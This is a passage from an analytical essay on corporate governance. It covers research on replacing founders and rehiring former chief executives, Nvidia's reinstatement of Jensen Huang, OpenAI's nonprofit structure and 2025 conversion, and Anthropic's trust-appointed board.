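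To find replacements unrelated to a firm's health, Ewens and Marx then used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join a competitor. When a state enforced these agreements more strictly, start-ups had more trouble hiring experienced executives, so they replaced fewer founders. They replaced more when a state relaxed its rules. Using only this variation, Ewens and Marx found that replacing a founder made a listing or an attractive sale more likely, the opposite of the earlier result. The benefit was greater for founders in top executive jobs, and it seemed greater when the founder left the company altogether. That last result counts against Schmidt's advice to "work it out", at least if that means finding the founder another role.

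The method assumes that non-compete laws affect a start-up's success only through the replacement of founders, which is debatable because the same laws also affect how easily it can hire engineers. The result also applies mainly to companies that can recruit a good replacement when the law makes it easier, and OpenAI's directors failed to recruit one. Few start-ups resemble OpenAI. Ewens and Marx cite an earlier study in which only 0.39% of venture-funded start-ups were worth $500 million or more when their investors sold their stakes, and OpenAI was already worth many times that.

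In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, Becker and Hvide found strong evidence that losing a founder harms a company. They studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs because a death, unlike a firing, is not usually a response to how the company is doing. Growth and profitability suffered badly and for a long time. Among larger start-ups, the founder's death reduced sales by about 60% on average, and the loss seemed to come more from the absence of the founder's special qualities than from the disruption of changing leaders.

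Both results could be right. Death removes founders regardless of how well they suit the job, while investors choose whom to replace and usually have time to find a successor. Founders may therefore be very valuable on average even though companies gain from replacing some of them. Chen (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, found that among 4,172 Danish start-ups, those that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, but the survivors grew considerably faster.

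In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), Wasserman used surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups from 2005 to 2012. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held more than half of the board seats. He estimated that each point lowered the company's valuation by 17.1% to 22.0%. The smaller figure comes from following the same companies over time, which rules out fixed differences between them as the cause.

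These percentages are slightly too high. They come from differences of 0.158 and 0.199 in the natural logarithm of the valuation, which correspond to falls of about 15% and 18%. They also do not show that founder control lowers a company's valuation, because Wasserman's tests do not establish which came first. Investors may instead demand more control when they put money into a promising company.

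The typical company in Wasserman's sample had 26 employees and had raised $7 million, so it was far smaller than either Apple or OpenAI. On his scale, Apple would have scored zero in 1985, even before Jobs lost his division, because Jobs was not chief executive and had no majority on the board. OpenAI would have scored one in November 2023, because Altman was chief executive but insiders held only half of the six board seats.

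### Research on bringing chief executives back

Schmidt's argument also depends on a successful return, and returns like Jobs's are unusual. Christopher Bingham of the University of North Carolina and his co-authors studied 167 "boomerang" chief executives, who returned to a post they had left, at large and medium-sized listed American companies between 1992 and 2017. They reported in MIT Sloan Management Review that annual stock performance was 10.1% lower under boomerangs than under more than 6,000 other chief executives. The difference remained when they compared boomerangs only with people hired in a crisis.

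Founders did particularly badly. They made up 4% of all the chief executives in the study but 44% of the boomerangs, and most performed poorly. After Michael Dell returned in 2007, his company's shares lost another 40% of their value before he took it private. There were exceptions, such as Ron Shaich at the restaurant chain Panera Bread, and Bingham and his co-authors called Jobs "a unique case". A smaller count was less discouraging. Of 35 returns at American listed companies since 2018, 16 were followed by positive share performance and 19 by negative, according to data from the research firm Insightia in Fortune (2023).

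This research fits Apple in 1997 fairly well, because Apple was a listed company in crisis. It is a poor guide to Altman. Bingham and his co-authors think boomerangs fail mainly because the company and its market have changed while they were away, and little can have changed at OpenAI in five days. Their other explanation, that a board may call back a former chief executive because it has not prepared anyone else, fits better.

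### Nvidia in November 2026

Aran and Pollman (2023), in *Ousted*, describe the Jobs story as a cautionary tale that led many founders to negotiate for shares with extra votes. But they argue that even a founder who controls the votes can be pushed out by poor results, legal trouble, or pressure from employees or the public. The same kind of pressure brought Altman back, even though he had no shares.

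Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, is a more recent example. Huang co-founded the company in 1993 and resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026. Five days later Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that Huang had disclosed behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct and that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" (Kahl, 2026, *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*). On 23 November the company announced that its directors had voted unanimously to take Huang back. The press soon compared him with Jobs and Altman (e.g. Shrivastav, 2026, *From Steve Jobs To Sam Altman*).

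The pressure came from different places than at OpenAI. *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value in a few weeks. Many technology founders campaigned for Huang. *Incompetent or pragmatic?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump said he had dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return.

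In its announcement, Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with Huang's candour and ability to lead, and that input from the US government had convinced them he posed no national security risk. Independent directors were still investigating. The board also set up a committee on national security and export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer. Jones remained chair, whereas most of the OpenAI directors who fired Altman lost their seats.

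Nvidia's board reversed itself within eleven days, even though an insider, finance chief Colette Kress, was in charge while Huang was away. But Kress was only an interim chief executive, and Linda Ford, who heads the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, told Fortune that the board had made no succession plan before the crisis. The reversal therefore may not show that having a successor matters less than the OpenAI case implied.

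Many governance experts criticised the directors. Charles Elson, formerly of the University of Delaware, saw "a total lack of backbone", and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale said the whole board should resign. Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins thought shareholders should demand a new board, according to Huamani and Chan (2026, *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*). Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School disagreed, saying that the board's job was to create long-term value for shareholders and that the stock market's reaction suggested the board had done so.

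Nvidia's shares were up about 34% by midday on the day of the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Investors clearly thought the company was worth far more with Huang, which supports Schmidt's belief that some founders are very hard to replace. But one day's trading is weak evidence about long-term value. Part of the rise may have reflected relief that the uncertainty was over, and part the board's failure to prepare a successor.

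Fried's defence also leaves out how the reversal affected the board's authority. Peter Jaworski, who teaches business ethics at Georgetown University, asked how the directors could now constrain Huang's behaviour. They can still dismiss him, but he has good reason to doubt that they would keep him out. The new committee and compliance officer may restrain him in other ways, though it is too early to tell.

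Even if Fried is right about Nvidia, his reasoning does not apply to OpenAI in 2023. Nvidia's directors owe their duty to a company owned by shareholders, while OpenAI's directors governed a charity and had to put its mission ahead of the value of the business.

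## Nonprofit control: what changes when directors serve a mission

The directors' duty to put OpenAI's mission first came from its unusual legal structure, which also left them with no shareholders to answer to.

### OpenAI's structure in November 2023

A nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was at the top of OpenAI's corporate structure. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people even at unfamiliar tasks, benefits all of humanity. A charity of this kind has no owners, so the sitting directors chose new directors.

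In 2019 the nonprofit created a capped-profit company, which could raise money from investors but limited what they could earn. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) puts the limit at 100 times the original investment, so $10 million could become at most $1 billion. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Between the nonprofit and the capped-profit company were a management company, through which the nonprofit exercised its control, and a holding company for the stakes of employees and other investors.

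Feldman and colleagues put Microsoft's minority stake at 49%, with a right to up to 75% of the profits until it had recovered its money. The nonprofit itself reportedly had only about 2%, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against OpenAI's later conversion. But none of the investors could vote for directors, so control of the company depended very little on who had funded it.

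Altman, who had no shares either, used to describe this as a safeguard. "The board can fire me," he told Bloomberg in the summer of 2023. "I think that's important." *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman* (Mollman, 2023) recalled the remark two days after the board fired him.

### Why OpenAI's valuation doesn't settle the question

Apple's directors in 1985 served the company and the shareholders who elected them. Apple's later market value is therefore relevant, though weak, evidence against their decision to remove Jobs.

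OpenAI was worth about $86 billion in the share sale that the firing interrupted and $852 billion by June 2026, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI's directors had a duty to see that AGI benefits humanity, and a company can become far more valuable while making that less likely. The tenfold rise under the reinstated Altman therefore does not suggest that they were wrong to fire him the way it would at an ordinary company.

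The valuation still matters somewhat, because money pays for research and the nonprofit now owns a large part of the company. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the nonprofit's holdings at the end of 2025. A defender of Altman's return could fairly say the mission has never had so much money behind it, but nearly all of this wealth is in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, and the nonprofit awarded only about $41 million in grants in 2025.

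A duty to humanity is hard to enforce. Nobody can yet measure whether AGI will turn out well, so directors could defend almost any decision as good for the mission. The people they serve can't vote them out. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

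### Was firing Altman within the directors' duty?

The argument for the directors is that their duty was to the mission. To fulfill that duty, they had to supervise the people building and selling the technology, and they relied on the chief executive for truthful information. They concluded that they could no longer trust Altman to provide it. If they were right, they could not know whether the company was still serving its mission, and replacing him was within their duty even if investors lost money.

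Most of this is convincing. The premise about Altman's honesty is disputed, but the directors did not have to prove it as a court would. The last step, from distrust to dismissal, is weaker. The directors could have demanded regular written reports or direct access to the safety staff, so the argument holds only if there was reason to think such measures would have failed. Their reason was presumably Altman's resistance to oversight, which Toner later described. WilmerHale's finding that the board acted within its discretion, but did not have to remove him, fits this reading.

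A stronger objection accepts that the directors had a duty to the mission but holds that firing Altman endangered it. OpenAI needed researchers, money and computing power to pursue its mission, and the firing put all three at risk. Mollman wrote that Microsoft had delivered only part of the money it had promised. If the employees had left for Microsoft, much of OpenAI's expertise would have moved to a company that no charity controlled.

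Sutskever testified that executives made a version of this argument to the board at the time, warning that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI and that this would go against its mission. He said Toner replied to the effect that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her reply has some basis in OpenAI's charter, though it sounds reckless. The charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The mission could therefore require OpenAI to give up its lead.

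But that reasoning didn't fit November 2023. The charter describes handing over to a project that shares OpenAI's values, but the employees were threatening to join Microsoft. The merger with Anthropic that the directors discussed would have been closer to the charter, but those talks had failed. By Monday, holding out would probably have damaged the mission more than giving in.

The board's silence is also harder to excuse at a nonprofit. Shareholders who dislike a dismissal can judge it by the company's results. OpenAI's employees could judge only whether the directors were acting for the mission, and the directors gave them a one-phrase explanation. Many of those employees had joined because of the mission, so they were the most likely to accept a reason based on it.

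The mission thus provides a good justification for the directors' right to dismiss Altman, but a much weaker one for how they did it. Directors with a duty to humanity still have to find a successor and learn what their main investor would do.

### Did the nonprofit form fail?

Lichtenberg and Ivanova argued the day after the firing that OpenAI's structure made the case different from Apple's, because its directors were obliged to create safe and beneficial AGI rather than to maximise shareholders' returns. They suggested that idealistic directors might have thought Altman was straying from that goal. Their point about the structure has held up better than their guess about the motive, since WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and not to the pace of development.

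Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, thought the employees and investors had overpowered a board that was supposed to be above them. "The tail thus appears to have wagged the dog," he wrote on the Sunday, before the outcome was certain. He added that this endangered the mission if the board's concerns had any substance.

Jeremy Kahn of Fortune had called the structure "basically a time bomb" the same day. He argued that OpenAI had in effect, though not formally, handed control to Microsoft by taking most of its money and computing power from the company. This explains why investors without a vote had so much influence. It also means OpenAI's dependence on one supplier was at least as much to blame as its charitable status.

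Academic writers tend to see the episode as a victory for profit. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review of three books on technology and power, the law professor Chesterman (2025) cites OpenAI as an example of the limits of nonprofit funding and repeats a verdict popular among commentators: "The money always wins." Feldman and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's public-spirited and commercial goals were apparently incompatible. They rely partly on early reports that the directors objected to rapid commercialisation, but WilmerHale's findings do not support those reports. In late 2024 they also thought OpenAI was nearly certain to become fully for-profit, but the nonprofit kept formal control.

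Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they had joined the board hoping OpenAI's structure could be a model for other AI companies. They now believed that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and they called on governments to regulate the industry. Their handling of the firing had drawn criticism, so an argument that moves some of the blame to the structure is convenient for them. But the argument does not depend on their having handled the firing well, because a mission-bound board that can succeed only when its directors make no serious mistakes is not a reliable safeguard.

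Sutskever blamed the OpenAI board's inexperience, which probably explains some of its mistakes. But Nvidia's shareholder-elected board also reversed itself within days, so a board can back down without being inexperienced or governing a nonprofit. The nonprofit form did leave OpenAI's directors unusually isolated, because investors and many employees stood to lose money from the firing and the directors had no shareholders of their own to support them.

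### The 2025 conversion

Altman's firing and return "kicked off the company's effort to restructure", according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Feldman and colleagues describe an October 2024 deal in which investors' funding would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to let a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit focused on charitable work in fields such as health and education. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to removing the nonprofit from control, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. It completed the rest of the conversion on 28 October.

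The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. At the conversion, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, then worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The main changes were these:

| | November 2023 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Managed it directly | Appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
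| Directors' duty when running the business | Mission first | Mission alone on safety and security; otherwise a balance with shareholders' interests |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit |

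Critics disagreed about whether the nonprofit got a fair price. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit should have received more than half of the company because it was giving up its claim to enormous profits if AGI succeeds. Not For Private Gain reached no firm view because OpenAI had not published the details of the old caps or the new share rights. It also raised the concern that a reward for a tenfold rise in the share price would encourage the Foundation to favour speed over caution.

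The attorneys general agreed, on certain conditions, not to object. California set out its conditions in a memorandum with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025), and Delaware's are very similar. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the Group's board meetings but may not sit on the board. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken its power over the Group's board.

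Not For Private Gain called this a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal but a significant downgrade from the old structure. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The 2023 firing is the obvious counterexample, although its reversal, on balance, supports his conclusion.

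### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk tried to undo the conversion in court. His 2024 lawsuit concerned the roughly $44 million he had given OpenAI between 2016 and 2020. By the trial, he wanted any damages to go to the nonprofit and Altman to lose his position.

Musk lost on 18 May 2026 because he had missed the deadline for bringing his claims under the statute of limitations. O'Brien wrote that the verdict removed an obstacle to a stock market listing. The verdict did not decide whether the conversion had betrayed the mission. A win for Musk would not have settled what the directors owed to the mission either, because the judge had excluded his claim for breach of fiduciary duty a year earlier. That leaves enforcement mainly to the two attorneys general.

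### Could today's board dismiss Altman?

The nonprofit could still remove the chief executive, but the process has changed. In 2023 its board managed the business and fired Altman itself. The 2025 conditions do not specify who can dismiss the chief executive, so the decision should fall to the Group's board under the usual rule. If those directors refused, the Foundation could replace them with people who would agree to the dismissal.

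In practice, the two boards have mostly the same members. After the conversion, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY joined both boards. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board but not the Group's. If nobody has left, the Group has nine directors, and five votes would be enough to dismiss Altman. D'Angelo, who voted to fire him in 2023, is one of the nine.

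This overlap weakens the Foundation as a check. Directors who had decided on one board to keep Altman would be unlikely to overrule themselves on the other. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, says directors with both roles would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain noted that if such directors were loyal mainly to the company, their powers would chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

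Those shareholders have gained some power too. A two-thirds vote can remove a Group director, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. These other shareholders held 74% of the shares at the conversion. If votes follow shares, they could remove a director against the Foundation's wishes only if the holders of about nine-tenths of those shares agreed. Microsoft could block them by siding with the Foundation. So shareholders are unlikely to save a chief executive this way, but they could remove some of the directors who dismissed him.

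The reason for a dismissal would also matter more than it did in 2023. The Group's directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. They could probably rely on that rule if they thought Altman had misled them about a safety review, but they would also have to weigh shareholders' interests if he had misled them about a financial interest. The Foundation's directors owe their duty to the mission in either case, which could matter if they had to replace the Group's board.

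Information is also still a problem. Kolter receives everything that the Group's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given about safety. That helps if the company's directors keep something from the Foundation, but not if the chief executive keeps it from all of them, which was the complaint in 2023. Stokel-Walker writes that Altman or someone he designates also decides for the company whether a model is safe enough to release, although the safety committee can step in.

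The biggest obstacle to dismissing Altman is probably still how employees and investors would react, and the Foundation now has much more to lose alongside them. If his dismissal cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation's shares would lose about $14 billion, based on their value at the end of 2025. That is roughly 340 times what the Foundation awarded in grants that year. OpenAI also filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026. A listing would let investors react to a dismissal within minutes, as Nvidia's investors did.

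If the directors tried to dismiss Altman again, the example of 2023 would help them, as would the regular meetings the attorneys general now hold with OpenAI. They might succeed if they had a successor ready and a reason they could state publicly. Without those, their legal power to dismiss him would probably be no more effective than it was in 2023.

### Anthropic's alternative

Stokel-Walker applies the same test to Anthropic, which became a listed company in November 2026. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but a separate trust appoints four of its seven directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they would not lose money if its share price fell, whereas the OpenAI Foundation would lose money if OpenAI's shares fell. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

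Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called Anthropic's arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which could protect the mission or make the trustees less independent. Even with the trust, the company depends on its staff and investors as much as OpenAI did in 2023. Frazier had seen no explicit rule giving Anthropic's board the final say on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.
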